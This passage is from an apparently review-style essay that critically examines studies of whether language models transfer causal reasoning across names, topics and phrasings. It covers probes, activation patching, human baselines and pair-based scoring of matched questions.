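| Language, 40 steps | 53.8 | |
| Language, 80 steps | 69.8 | 50.7 |
| Graphs for 40 steps, then language for 40 | 78.2 | 57.3 |
| Language for 40 steps, then graphs for 40 | 43.1 | 16.9 |
| Code for 40 steps, then language for 40 | 38.2 | |

The successful order includes training in ordinary language, so its 78.2% doesn't measure transfer to an unseen surface. The dialect column does, because no model had trained on that phrasing, but the 6.6-point advantage there was not statistically significant. OLMo-2-7B showed a significant advantage in the dialect (56.9% against 43.1%) but almost none in ordinary language.

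It is less clear what the model learned from the graph stage. Lin and colleagues compare this stage with more language training, but not with a graph task that needs a different procedure. The model might have learned to find longest paths, or just to write out its working and compare alternatives before answering. Starting with code problems that require the same calculation lowered the final score, so a shared procedure isn't enough to raise it. In another experiment, starting with code versions of math problems raised accuracy on physics problems from 13.5% to 23.0%, which looks more like a general benefit. Training one copy of the model on longest paths and another on shortest paths, in identical layouts, would help distinguish these explanations.

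The researchers interpret the successes as a kind of analogy. After graph-then-language training, a test problem's score correlated slightly more with its similarity to one of the closest training problems (0.265) than with the number of similar training problems (0.245). Each figure is the best of several settings, and the 0.02 difference is only weak evidence for this interpretation.

### What to hold out of training

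A new surface can differ from the training surface in several ways, and each supports a different conclusion.

| To show that learning carries over to new... | Keep out of training | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Names | The test's variable names | Train with X1 and X2, test with VAR_A and VAR_B |
| Topics | Every story on the test's topic | Train on economics, test on weather |
| Phrasing | The test's sentence templates and layout | Train on "A causes B", test on "B depends on A" |
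| Graphs | Every graph with the test's pattern of arrows | Train on common causes and chains, test on common effects |

Holding out the graph tests whether the model has learned a general method for causal questions. To test whether it can transfer a particular structure to a new surface, the evaluator has to keep that structure in training and hold out the names, topics and phrasing together. The training stories should also pair each topic with more than one structure, so that the model can't learn to answer "less likely" whenever the topic is economics. A second copy of the model, trained on the same number of stories with a different structure, would show how much of any gain comes from general practice with the task.

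A result in Yu's study shows why holding out names isn't enough to test whether a model has learned causal structure. As a baseline for another method, Yu trained Qwen2.5-7B on 1,500 CLadder questions with their original names. On 200 new questions, its accuracy rose from 62.5% to 85.0% with original names and from 54.5% to 75.5% with placeholders, which were unseen in training. Yu stresses that the gap between the two grew from 8.0 to 9.5 points, but accuracy with placeholders still rose 21 points, nearly as much as with original names. Much of what the model learned evidently didn't depend on the names. However, the training and test questions shared templates, so it could have learned to compare two numbers, the shortcut that Clarke and colleagues found in CLadder.

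### Training on both versions together

Yu's main method, Vernier, trains the model on two versions of each question, one with the original names and one with placeholders. It rewards correct answers to both and penalizes differences between the model's yes-or-no probabilities for the two versions. Training adjusts only a small set of weights added to the original model.

Vernier's purpose is to explain the name gap. The placeholder version may lose information the model needs, or the information may survive but the model reads it out differently when the names change. Yu calls the second possibility representational misalignment and concludes that it is the better explanation.

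After the training, Qwen2.5-7B scored 86.8% with original names and 89.3% with placeholders. Llama-3.1-8B went from just over 50% on both versions to almost 95%. The penalty for assigning different probabilities to the two versions contributed little, since training on both versions without it closed the gap almost as well. Larger samples of CLadder questions showed that the gap was already small before training.

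These scores are evidence that the text still contains the information needed to answer the questions, because a model couldn't answer 89% of balanced yes-or-no questions correctly without it. They don't show that this information is about causes, because the number-comparison shortcut uses only the numbers, which the placeholders don't change.

The new skill also depended partly on the placeholders used. Yu trained Qwen2.5-14B with X1 and X2, then tested it with VAR_A and VAR_B. Accuracy with the new placeholders rose from 53.0% to 77.5%, but accuracy with the original names rose more, from 61.5% to 92.0%, widening the gap from 8.5 to 14.5 points.

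### A probe for the missing names

While a language model processes a prompt, each layer computes a long list of numbers for every token. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict some fact about the prompt from one of these lists. If the probe succeeds on new prompts, the fact can be recovered from the model's activity at that layer and token.

Yu trained probes to identify a question's variable names from the activity at its last token, choosing from the 11 most common names and "other". Yu trained the probes on questions with the original names, then tested whether they could identify those names when placeholders had replaced them. After Vernier training, the probes' accuracy rose from 48.0% to 69.5% for Qwen2.5-7B, by 9 points for the 14B version, and by 12 points for the 32B version.

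Yu takes this as evidence that Vernier doesn't close the gap by erasing the story. That is reasonable, but knowing that X1 was once "alarm" doesn't help to calculate a probability. The remaining words can also reveal the story, such as "set" and "ringing" in the alarm question. A more relevant probe would predict which way an arrow points, using pairs of questions with the same names but opposite arrows.

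### Copying activity from one run to another

Activation patching tests whether internal activity affects the answer. The researcher runs the model on one prompt, saves the numbers at a chosen layer and token, and writes them over the corresponding numbers while the model processes a second prompt. The rest of the computation then continues as usual. If the second answer changes, the copied numbers contained something that influences it.

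Yu copied the last token's activity, at a layer about 80% of the way through Qwen2.5-7B, from the original version of a question into its placeholder version. With this change, the model's answer matched its answer to the original version 97% of the time. Yu also copied activity from other questions. The table shows the results for all four conditions in the model before Vernier training.

| Where the copied activity came from | Match with the answer under original names | Accuracy on the placeholder version |
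|---|---|---|
| Nothing copied | | 53.5% |
| The same question with original names | 97.0% | 60.5% |
| Another question to which the model gave the same answer | 96.5% | 62.0% |
| A random question | 68.5% | 51.0% |
| A question to which the model gave the opposite answer | 17.5% | 41.0% |

Patching from an unrelated question with the same answer worked as well as patching from the matching question. The patch therefore seems to copy a nearly finished "yes" or "no", with no sign that it also carries causal structure. This result fits both of Yu's hypotheses. By that layer, the model may already have reached a different answer to the placeholder version, and copying the original answer over it doesn't reveal what went wrong earlier.

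### Where Vernier failed

Vernier reduced the gap for several other models without meeting Yu's criteria for success. Phi-3-mini's gap fell from 4.5 points to zero mainly because its accuracy with original names dropped from 58.5% to 55.0%, and two of the three internal measures didn't change. Gemma-2-2B improved on both versions, but its intermediate yes-or-no probabilities for the two versions moved further apart. Equal scores on matched questions can come from different changes inside a model.

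Mistral-7B reached 98.0% and 99.5% on the two versions of CLadder, but its score on GSM8K, the school math test, fell from 52.5% to 16.0%. Gentler training avoided most of that loss, but the model then scored about 60% on both versions of CLadder. Size mattered within the Qwen family, where the 1.5B model failed in all three runs and the 3B model succeeded in all three. Size doesn't explain the other cases, since Phi-3-mini is larger than the successful 3B model.

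On CRASS, which was not used in the training, Qwen2.5-7B's gap fell from 35.0 to 23.7 points and the 14B model's from 27.4 to 16.8. On e-CARE, the gap fell by only two points for the 7B model and one point for the 14B model. Training can therefore close some of the CRASS gap, although many CRASS questions may lack a needed premise once placeholders replace the nouns.

### A causal signal that transfers between benchmarks?

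Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, argue that a model's internal activity often contains the right answer to a causal question even when its yes-or-no answer is wrong. They tested nine models on 80 of CLadder's anti-commonsense questions. A probe trained on commonsense questions recovered what they call the evidence-supported answer at least 96.9% of the time, while the models' own answers were right between 35.0% and 52.5% of the time. They conclude that the models revert to common sense when answering.

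If that were so, the models should do well when common sense is right. But Qwen2.5-7B scored only 53.7% on the commonsense questions and 50.0% on the others, so it seems to have been close to guessing on both.

The probe also had an easier task than the models. Ding and Zhang paired questions about whether A causes B with questions about whether B causes A, and trained the probe to tell the two directions apart, which doesn't require working out the answer to either question. They acknowledge that question format is partly confounded with the labels the probe learned. The probe was probably scored on both directions of each pair, while the models were scored on the 80 original questions. Several of the probe's scores are 99.4%, which is impossible on 80 questions but equals 159 out of 160.

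In their experiment most relevant to transfer, they applied a probe trained on CLadder to CounterBench without retraining it. The table gives the probe's accuracy on CounterBench's "adjacent" and "transitive" questions, using activity from different layers of Qwen2.5-7B. Guessing would score 50%.

| Layer | Adjacent | Transitive |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 65.0% | 70.0% |
| 16 | 50.6% | 60.6% |
| 20 | 76.9% | 89.4% |
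| 24 | 84.4% | 91.3% |
| 28 | 72.5% | 85.0% |

Ding and Zhang emphasize layer 24, which they identified from these same results, so its figures are somewhat inflated. But the probe also scores well above chance at layers 20 and 28, so the transfer isn't just a result of picking the best layer. CounterBench uses invented names, so the probe can't be relying on familiar cause-and-effect pairs.

The probe could still be relying on word order. If both benchmarks usually mention a cause before its effect, it can succeed by checking whether the question names the two variables in the same order as the story. To rule this out, half of the stories should mention the effect first, as in "B depends on A".

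Ding and Zhang found that their probes were sensitive to wording. They wrote CLadder questions in five ways, including a passive version and a Chinese one. Probes trained on one wording averaged 67.2% on the others, and a probe trained on the passive version scored 50.0% on the original. They ran these tests at layer 16, where transfer to CounterBench was also poor. Repeating them at layer 24 would show whether the signal at that layer transfers across wordings.

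A probe's failure to transfer is also hard to interpret. In another test, the researchers left two related kinds of story out of a probe's training. The probe then classified only 8.3% of one kind correctly, although the model answered every question right. The information was available to the model, but the probe had learned a cue that indicated the wrong label in the new stories.

### Patching between domains

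Ding and Zhang also patched 42 anti-commonsense questions that Qwen2.5-7B had answered wrongly, using activity from commonsense questions it had answered correctly. This corrected 24 answers, compared with 13 when the activity came from random questions. But they overwrote the last token's activity after the model's final block, and the model computes its next token from that activity alone. The model should therefore repeat the other question's answer, and the 24 corrections may be the cases in which that answer happened to be right.

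Shan (2026), in *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer*, avoided this problem with a task about sequences. The numbers 0 to 15 and the letters a to p each form a loop, and Qwen2.5-7B must name the next or previous item. Shan recorded the model's activity when it was asked for the number before 3 and the number after 3, then subtracted the second recording from the first. Adding this difference when the model is asked for the letter after i should push its answer from j towards h. Copying an answer from the number task couldn't produce h, because those answers, 2 and 4, correspond to c and e.

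The added difference moved the model's preference 55% of the way from the "next" answer to the "previous" one, averaged over all 16 starting points and both directions of transfer. Random changes of the same size moved it about 3% of the way, and differences taken from the wrong pair of operations moved it 29%, so roughly half of the effect was specific to the operation. The gap between the correct and wrong pairs was 37 percentage points in one direction between numbers and letters and 16 in the other.

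This was the only one of 36 planned combinations of wording, domains and operations to pass both rounds of testing. Shan could not test most of them because the model did the basic task too poorly, which makes the low pass count weaker evidence against transfer. Five passed the first round. In the second, one of those passed again, two failed and two were no longer testable. Repeating the successful test with different software gave the same numbers, which checks the code but adds no data. The result is a small, well-controlled example of an operation carrying over from one set of symbols to another in one model. Counting forwards and backwards is much simpler than reasoning from a causal graph, and both sequences have a familiar order.

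### Is the information used, and is it about structure?

A probe that works on a new surface shows that information can be recovered there, but the model may not use it. In *The Curious Case of Analogies*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2025) looked for unused information in word analogies such as "*Persuasion* is to Jane Austen as *1984* is to". They took analogies the model had got wrong and replaced the first pair with one from an analogy it had solved. Where the answer was still wrong, they copied the activity at "Jane Austen" to the position of "as", which comes between the pairs. This corrected up to 38.1% of the remaining errors, which suggests that the model had identified the relation but hadn't passed it on. The figure comes from the best combination of layers, so an evaluator should choose the layers on one set of analogies and measure the effect on another, with activity from unrelated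 analogies as a control.

Removing information is another way to test whether a model uses it. The evaluator deletes the part of the activity that the probe relies on and checks whether the answers get worse, then deletes a random part of the same size for comparison. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, used this control in a task where models name a thing from its description, such as "moon" from "Earth's natural satellite". They conclude that the models' predictions depend on a set of internal features that stays organized in much the same way when the examples in the prompt change. Evaluators could run the same test on features that distinguish one causal graph from another.

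For causal structure, the evaluator also needs to show that a patch transfers the causal arrows and not an answer. Suppose low air pressure and high ozone each cause low humidity in the weather story, while low savings cause both low interest rates and high trade deficits in the economy story. The evaluator copies activity from the sentences that describe the economy's arrows into the matching sentences of the weather story, and only then asks the model whether learning that air pressure is low makes high ozone more likely.

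| What the weather question states about humidity | Normal answer | If the patch carries the arrows | If the patch carries the answer "no change" |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is low | Less likely | No change | No change |
| Nothing | No change | More likely | No change |

The second row, unlike the first, can distinguish the two explanations, because only a model that uses the new arrows should answer "more likely". If the patch has no effect, that would be weaker evidence, because the model may store the arrows at other tokens or layers.

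A probe that transfers to a new dataset may also be tracking phrasing that both datasets share. Lee and colleagues trained probes to distinguish pairs of analogous stories from pairs that only sounded alike, and accuracy averaged 82.9% across the middle layers of Qwen2.5-14B. But the analogous stories shared few nouns and the others shared many, so the probes could have learned to classify pairs with fewer shared nouns as analogous. Including analogous pairs that share many nouns and non-analogous pairs that share few, as in ARN's near and far combinations, would remove this cue.

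For causal stories, foils with reversed arrows serve the same purpose if causes come first in half of the sentences and effects in the other half. The evaluator should train the probe on several phrasings, test it on one left out of training, and choose the layer using separate data. The evaluator should also run the same test on a classifier given only the words and their order. If this classifier does as well as the probe, the probe's success isn't evidence that the model represents the causal structure.

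## How do people perform on the same tests?

Researchers can't overwrite the activity in a person's brain as they can in a model, so they compare people with models by giving both the same questions. People's answers are uneven too, and few would conclude from this that people can't reason about causes. Similarly, a model that solves a story about the economy but not the matching story about the weather doesn't necessarily lack a general grasp of causes.

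### Two causes and one effect

Forty-eight students answered 11 questions about Rehder and Waldmann's common-effect stories, and in February 2026 Dettki and colleagues gave the same questions to more than 20 models. People and models both judged the effect more likely when more causes were present, but they differed on how the two causes relate to each other.

The students explained away only weakly, lowering their estimate of how likely one cause was by about 0.1 when the other was present. In *Causal Strengths and Leaky Beliefs*, Dettki (2025) found that 27 of 30 models and settings explained away, 24 of them more strongly than the students.

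The students also rated one cause as more likely when the other was present, even when they knew nothing about the effect. In that case the two causes should be independent. Most models gave nearly the same answer whether or not the other cause was present, but eight treated the causes as related when they had to answer immediately. Step-by-step reasoning helped most of the eight but could make others, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku, worse.

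The models' apparent advantage over the students may not reflect better reasoning, because the stories state no probabilities and so the questions have no single correct answer. The table uses the noisy-OR formula to show what three readers with different assumptions should answer if each cause is present half the time.

| Chance of the effect from background factors | Chance that each cause produces the effect | Probability of one cause, other absent | Probability of one cause, other present | Drop |
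|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| 10% | 80% | 0.89 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| 50% | 70% | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.10 |

Someone who thinks savings are often low for other reasons should explain away about as weakly as the students did. The models that explained away most strongly gave answers that fit the opposite assumption. According to Dettki, those answers fit a chance of 10% or less that the effect occurs without the listed causes, and causes that work at least 75% of the time. The prompts didn't specify whether to consider unmentioned causes, so people and models may have interpreted the task differently.

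Background causes probably don't account for the whole gap. The average strengths that an earlier study fitted to the students' answers imply a drop of roughly 0.18, nearly twice the drop the students showed. The students also answered with a slider from 0 to 100 that started at 50, which may have pulled their estimates toward the middle and made the drop smaller.

Neither explanation covers the students' other deviation, treating independent causes as related. Any belief that the two causes go together in the real world should largely cancel out across the stories, because they varied which state of each variable counted as present. This deviation is therefore better evidence of a human bias than the weak explaining away is.

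### Did the topic change the answers?

The models' answers in the 2026 study didn't differ significantly between topics. But in 2025, Dettki and colleagues tested four older models on the same questions and concluded that knowledge of the topics influenced their answers. The four models also reasoned about the causes in very different ways.

| | Explaining away | Effect of one cause on belief in the other, with nothing known about the effect |
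|---|---|---|
| Students | Weak | More likely |
| GPT-4o | Strongest | Slightly less likely |
| Claude 3 Opus | Stronger than the students | Almost none |
| GPT-3.5 | Absent | More likely, by more than for the students |
| Gemini Pro | Absent | More likely, by more than for the students |

Dettki and colleagues fitted a causal model to the answers and let the two causes have different strengths. The strengths differed by 0.12 for the average student and by at least 0.45 for each language model. They also varied more between versions of the stories for the language models than for the students. The researchers inferred that the language models had used knowledge of economics, weather and sociology to estimate the strengths.

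This doesn't necessarily conflict with the later result. The models in the 2026 study were mostly newer, and its coarse comparison of the spread of answers could miss a model that treated one cause as much stronger than the other in every story. The researchers also pooled the stories before fitting their causal model, so the fit couldn't show differences between topics.

The students also had less knowledge to draw on than a language model, because Rehder and Waldmann chose topics that undergraduates were unlikely to know well. A student who ignores the topic may be reasoning abstractly, or may just know little about trade deficits. Economists would be a fairer comparison for a model trained on economics textbooks. Using knowledge of the topic also isn't a mistake when the story doesn't state how strong the causal links are.

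The 2026 study also tested the effect of replacing the variable names with random ten-character strings, and of adding irrelevant sentences, either filler text or explanations from another story. Combining these changes with immediate or step-by-step answers gave eight conditions. Gemini 2.5 Pro reasoned almost identically in all eight. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a smaller model, varied much more when it answered immediately.

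No people took the random-string or distracting versions, so the study can't show whether these versions confuse models more than people. A student told that "u8jzPde0Ig" causes "epfJBdOKh8" might also lose track of which variable is which. Caliper's results have the same gap, since a drop in accuracy with placeholders would mean something different if people's accuracy fell just as far.

### When people find one version harder

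People can solve a problem in one form and fail at it in another. In Peter Wason's card task, four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with D on one side has 3 on the other. To test the rule, a person has to turn over the D and the 7, but many choose the 3 instead of the 7. If the cards represent customers and the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21, far more people correctly turn over the cards for a beer drinker and a 16-year-old.

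Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, cite a study in which even mathematicians scored below 50% on an abstract version of the card task. They gave people and several older models new versions of this task and other logic problems, including judging whether a conclusion follows from two statements. For example, if all students read and some readers are professors, it doesn't follow that some students are professors. People and all the models did better when the correct judgment agreed with common beliefs, as it does here. An argument of the same invalid form is more tempting when it concludes that some students write essays, because people already believe that.

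The two card tasks differ in more than their topic. A card that breaks the letter rule makes the rule false, but a customer who breaks the drinking rule doesn't make that rule false. People may therefore find it more natural to look for violations in the drinking version.

Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, extended the comparison to everyday causes. They gave 142 people and 46 language models short scenarios with two possible completions. In one, coffee is on the table, someone turns on the stove, and the reader chooses whether the coffee gets warmer or colder. Of the people, 79% correctly chose "colder". When stew replaced the coffee, fewer than 1% did.

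People were right 71% of the time overall. Inattention doesn't seem to explain their mistakes, because a second group often repeated its errors when asked the same questions again, and wrote justifications for them. Participants were right 64% of the time about whether a distant place such as Chicago stays north of someone who turns around, and 58% of the time about nearby objects such as a painting.

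Studdiford and Lupyan also cite a 1985 study by Kotovsky and colleagues as evidence that people who solve one problem may fail to solve another with the same structure. People can also be inconsistent in applying a rule they know. For example, people who can explain how to recognize an even number sometimes call 798 odd.

If people can reason abstractly but still respond to irrelevant content, as these findings suggest, then the same sensitivity in a model doesn't prove that it can't reason abstractly. If a model solves only one of two matched stories, an evaluator needs more evidence before concluding that it lacks the causal structure they share.

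But the argument gives no positive reason to believe that a model has the structure. For people, there is other evidence, because, as Studdiford and Lupyan note, a person who puts the painting on the wrong side can step back and see the mistake. Showing that a model has the structure requires separate evidence, such as correct answers to foils and to questions about interventions.

### Do similar errors come from a similar process?

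Studdiford and Lupyan draw a stronger conclusion, that everyday causal reasoning in both people and models relies heavily on pattern matching. Part of their evidence comes from attention heads, the components of a language model that move information between tokens. Some heads responded more to changes in irrelevant content, such as replacing a painting with a mountain, and others responded more to changes in relations, such as replacing north with south.

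They then switched off the content-sensitive and relation-sensitive heads separately in Gemma 4 12B, the model whose pattern of answers best matched people's. Switching off the content-sensitive heads reduced the match more than switching off random heads did, while switching off the relation-sensitive heads reduced it less. Both results held on average across the 15 best-matching models.

Switching off the content-sensitive heads also reduced the models' accuracy more, so the match with people may have fallen partly because the models were worse at the task. The experiment shows only which parts of a model produce humanlike answers, and people could arrive at those answers in another way. Studdiford and Lupyan acknowledge that their results don't rule out abstract models of the world in either people or language models.

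Content may also change which causal structure a reader infers without affecting how well the reader uses it. Unlike the economy story, the stew question doesn't state the causal arrows, so readers have to work out whether the stove affects the stew. Someone who assumes that the stew is on the stove would add an arrow the writer didn't intend, then reason correctly from it.

The strongest models' answers also matched people's less closely, because these models avoided many of the common mistakes. DeepSeek-R1 scored 90% and GPT-5.2 scored 87%, both well above people, while Gemma 4 12B scored only 61%.

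### When people and models make opposite errors

Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) found in *The Riddle Riddle* that people and models had nearly the same overall accuracy on a test but failed on different questions. They collected 30 riddles and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one riddle, a cowboy arrives on Sunday, stays one night and leaves on Sunday, which is possible because Sunday is the name of his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so there is nothing to explain. The altered riddles are foils, though most don't involve causal graphs.

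The researchers tested nine models and 100 people. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| People | 50.5 | 80.5 |
| Average of nine models | 84.9 | 50.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7 | 34.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0 | 86.0 |

Averaged across original and altered riddles, people scored 65.8% and the models 67.9%, so a comparison of total scores would have missed the difference. The models had looked for a trick in 91% of the altered riddles they got wrong. Memory contributed to these errors, since a model that could recite more of a riddle from its opening words was more likely to solve the original and less likely to solve the altered version.

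However, the people and models worked under different conditions. The researchers discarded eight answers from people who already knew the riddle but kept the models' answers to riddles they had probably memorized. Each person saw three original and three altered riddles, and so could have noticed that some had plain answers. The models saw each riddle in a separate prompt, often followed by "How is this possible?", which encourages looking for a trick. The models also answered without extended reasoning, while people had paper and no time limit.

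These differences could explain some of the gap, but Gemini 3.1 Pro did well on the altered riddles under the same conditions as the other models. So not all language models fail, even without extended reasoning. Giving people one riddle each and letting the models reason at length would make the comparison fairer.

In another study, models relied on surface features less than people did. Liu, Dubova and colleagues (*Assessing the Effect of Cross-Domain Mapping on Creativity*, 2026) asked 140 people and seven models to invent product features. Half of the people, and the models in half of their prompts, had to borrow a property from an unrelated source. Given a pickle as inspiration for a car, many people suggested bumpy green paint, while a model proposed tiny capsules of brine that would seal scratches and prevent corrosion.

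The first author rated all 1,400 borrowed ideas on a scale from 1, for copying only appearance, to 5, for copying only a mechanism or organizing principle. The models' ideas clustered near 5 and people's near 1. The only rater knew what the study was about, so expectations could have influenced the scores. A second rater who didn't know which ideas came from models would help rule this out.

An automatic measure gave some support. People's borrowed ideas used more words associated with the senses and bodily movement than the models' did (3.11 against 3.07). When there was no source to borrow from, people used fewer of these words than the models (3.02 against 3.08), so the first result doesn't just reflect a general preference for them. But these differences are tiny, and a word about touch or movement can also describe a mechanism.

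Even if the ratings are right, they measure what people and models chose to borrow. The instructions asked for a property of the source, and greenness is a property. When Liu and colleagues told several models to respond like an artist interested in appearances, they also suggested pickle-green cars. When told to respond like a lazy person, the models still gave mostly structural ideas, which is weak evidence against the explanation that people just tried less hard. Neither result shows whether people could have transferred the mechanism if the task had required it, as the radiation problem does.

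### What a human baseline can establish

People's scores are most useful for checking that a test is solvable. People got about four in five of the altered riddles right, so those are solvable. The stew question fails this check, and an evaluator should find out how people understood it before counting "warmer" as a failure of causal reasoning. The check works only if people take the same versions as the models. High human scores on the original economy story, for instance, wouldn't show that the version with random strings is readable.

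A human baseline also lets the evaluator compare errors question by question. A single measure of similarity can hide important differences. On the common-effect questions, the best models' answers had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with the students' answers, even though most models explained away more than the students did and kept the causes independent. The evaluator can judge how close a match is by checking how well people predict one another. In 15 of Studdiford and Lupyan's 22 groups of questions, Gemma 4 12B predicted individual participants about as well as the participants' average did.

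A close match doesn't prove that people and models use the same mechanism. Suppose a person and a model both answer that the stew gets warmer. The person may have pictured a pot on the stove, while the model may have linked "stove" to "warmer". To separate these explanations, the evaluator could add that the table is in another room. The person should then change their answer, but a model relying on that word association would not. If both changed their answers, that would rule out this difference, but they could still have reached the new answer in different ways.

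## How should transfer be scored, and when is a difference only noise?

A model that correctly answers 60% of the economy questions and 60% of the matching weather questions may have solved the same problems in both settings or a different set in each. Average accuracy doesn't distinguish these cases, so an evaluator judging transfer needs a score that does and an estimate of how much that score would vary across repeated tests.

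### Four measures

The simplest measure is the difference in accuracy between two surfaces:

gap = accuracy on surface 1 − accuracy on surface 2

For example, the name gap is zero whenever as many answers change from wrong to right on the new surface as from right to wrong, so a gap of zero doesn't show that the answers stayed the same.

When a task takes repeated attempts, as in the escape rooms, evaluators can use the proportional saving:

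saving = (attempts without the source − attempts with it) / attempts without the source

Finding three solutions takes at least three attempts, which limits the percentage of attempts a player can save. A player who needs nine attempts without the source can save at most 67%, while one who needs 20 can save up to 85%. Counting every failed run as 30 attempts also hides how many attempts the player would have needed to succeed.

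For matched pairs, the evaluator can count how often the model gets both members right:

pair score = pairs with both members right / all pairs

*CARETS* (2022), a test suite of questions about images, distinguishes this from self-consistency, which requires only that the model's answer stays the same when it should and changes when it should, whether or not the answer is correct.

For foils, the measure is:

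foil score = cases with the matched version and its foil both right / all cases

Suppose there are two possible answers, each correct half the time. A model that always gives the same answer has a pair score of 50% and a foil score of zero. A model that guesses separately on every question scores 25% on both measures.

### Equal accuracy, different pair scores

The table shows two invented models that each answered 100 matched pairs.

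| Result | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Both stories right | 50 | 36 |
| Only the economy story right | 10 | 24 |
| Only the weather story right | 10 | 24 |
| Neither right | 30 | 16 |
| Accuracy on each topic | 60% | 60% |
| Pair score | 50% | 36% |

Both models have a gap of zero, but Model B's success on one story is unrelated to its success on the other, since 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36.

Johnson and Marasović (2023), in *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?*, work out which pair scores are possible at a given accuracy. With average accuracy a, the pair score can't exceed a or fall below 2a − 1 (or zero, if that is negative). At 60% accuracy, it must lie between 20% and 60%. They also calculate how often the pair score would be the same or lower if the same number of right answers were distributed at random. On 100 pairs, a model with 65% accuracy and a pair score of 45% scores at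 least as high as 93% of the random arrangements. For a model with 75% accuracy and a pair score of 55%, the figure is only 37%, although both scores are higher.

Beating the random arrangements doesn't prove that a model recognized a shared structure, because the two members of a pair also tend to be equally hard. Suppose a model treats every story separately and gets 90% right when the arithmetic is easy and 30% right when it is hard. With equal numbers of easy and hard pairs, its accuracy is 60%, but its pair score is 45% rather than the 36% expected from random arrangement. Johnson and Marasović acknowledge that their calculation treats all questions as equally difficult.

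Real models can also have stable averages and unstable answers. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on paraphrased questions about facts and mathematics. On TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions, GPT-3.5 scored 52.3% with the original wording and 52.7% when each question was scored by its most common result across wordings. Yet the two results differed for 16.5% of the questions, though some of these changes were between a wrong answer and no attempt. Across models and tests, average accuracy typically changed by no more than five points, while results changed on as many as 23% of questions.

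Faghih and colleagues also report how often a model answers every wording of a question correctly and how often it answers at least one correctly. They treat the second figure as an estimate of what the model knows but doesn't reliably retrieve. That is more reasonable for their open-ended questions than for yes-or-no questions, where guessing on five wordings produces at least one right answer 97% of the time.

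### Do 91.3% of reasoning gains depend on knowledge?

Abdaljalil and colleagues used a pair measure on IsoSci, a set of 144 matched science pairs. They made five comparisons between a reasoning configuration and a standard one. Two comparisons switched reasoning on and off in the same model, and three used different models. They counted a gain whenever the reasoning configuration answered a question correctly and the standard one didn't.

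Across the five comparisons, they found 69 pairs in which at least one member improved. In 63 of these pairs (91.3%), only one member improved. They conclude that these gains depend on knowledge, because better reasoning should have improved both members.

The table gives their counts. The last column is a recalculation from those counts and does not appear in the paper.

| Comparison | Gain on original only | Gain on partner only | Gain on both | Expected on both if independent |
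|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini and GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 11 | 0 | 0.38 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on and off | 12 | 5 | 2 | 0.68 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, reasoning on and off | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0.05 |
| DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0.08 |
| QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-72B | 11 | 3 | 4 | 0.73 |
| Total | 41 | 22 | 6 | 1.9 |

For Qwen3-32B, 14 of the 144 originals and 7 of the 144 partners improved. If gains on the two members of a pair were independent, we would expect about 0.68 pairs (14 × 7 / 144) to improve on both. Across all five comparisons, we would expect a total of 1.9 such pairs, and about 97% of the pairs with any gain would improve on only one member.

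The observed 91.3% is therefore lower than it would be if the members of each pair were independent. Shared gains occurred six times, about three times as often as independence predicts. Under independence, six or more would occur only 1% to 2% of the time, though this estimate is rough because all five comparisons used the same questions. The excess could come from better reasoning that helps with both members, or from the two members being similarly difficult. Four of the six came from comparing QwQ-32B with a different, larger model, so they may be unrelated to reasoning mode.

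The ratio is high mainly because gains were rare. If each member of a pair independently has a 5% chance of improving, only one member will improve in about 97% of the pairs with any gain. If the chance is 50%, that share falls to about 67%. Because the ratio depends so much on how common gains are, it can't measure what kind of gains they are.

A ceiling effect raises the ratio further. A pair can improve on both members only if the standard configuration got both wrong. Gemini answered 62% of the questions correctly without reasoning, so if its errors were independent, it got both members wrong in only about 21 pairs. When it had already answered one member correctly, an improvement in general reasoning could appear only on the other, and the ratio would count it as knowledge. Abdaljalil and colleagues recognize this problem and call their ratio an upper bound.

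### Gains need to be compared with losses

Many of the gains may be noise. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3-32B gained 21 correct answers and lost 20, while Gemini gained 8 and lost 9. We would expect numbers like these if reasoning had no benefit and some answers changed at random. A random change usually affects only one member of a pair, so the ratio would count it as a gain that depends on knowledge.

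The prompt also told both configurations to think step by step, so the comparison was not between reasoning and no reasoning. In the 20 pairs of responses that Abdaljalil and colleagues inspected, the final responses were about equally long with or without a separate reasoning block.

o3-mini gained 16 answers over GPT-4o-mini but lost 87. It had beaten GPT-4o-mini by 19 points on GPQA Diamond, a much harder science test. The researchers infer that the choice of benchmark determines which model looks better, but a fault in how their program extracted o3-mini's answers could also explain the reversal.

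Missing answers also complicate the results. In the three main comparisons, which covered IsoSci and three other benchmarks, 23% of the 10,926 calls produced no valid response, mostly because the output reached its length limit. Qwen3-32B gave no valid response to 88 of the 288 IsoSci questions when it used reasoning and to 86 when it did not, and the main analysis scored these as wrong. The published counts imply that only six questions had a valid response with reasoning but not without it, so missing answers can explain at most six of the 21 gains. Removing every question with a missing answer lowered the ratio for the three main comparisons only from 95.3% to 94.4%.

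*Fragile Reasoning* (2026) also counts changes in only one direction. It tested models on 677 pairs of school math problems and recorded a "flip" when a model solved the original but failed the reworded version. If 10% of answers changed from right to wrong and 10% from wrong to right, the flip rate would be 10% even though accuracy hadn't changed.

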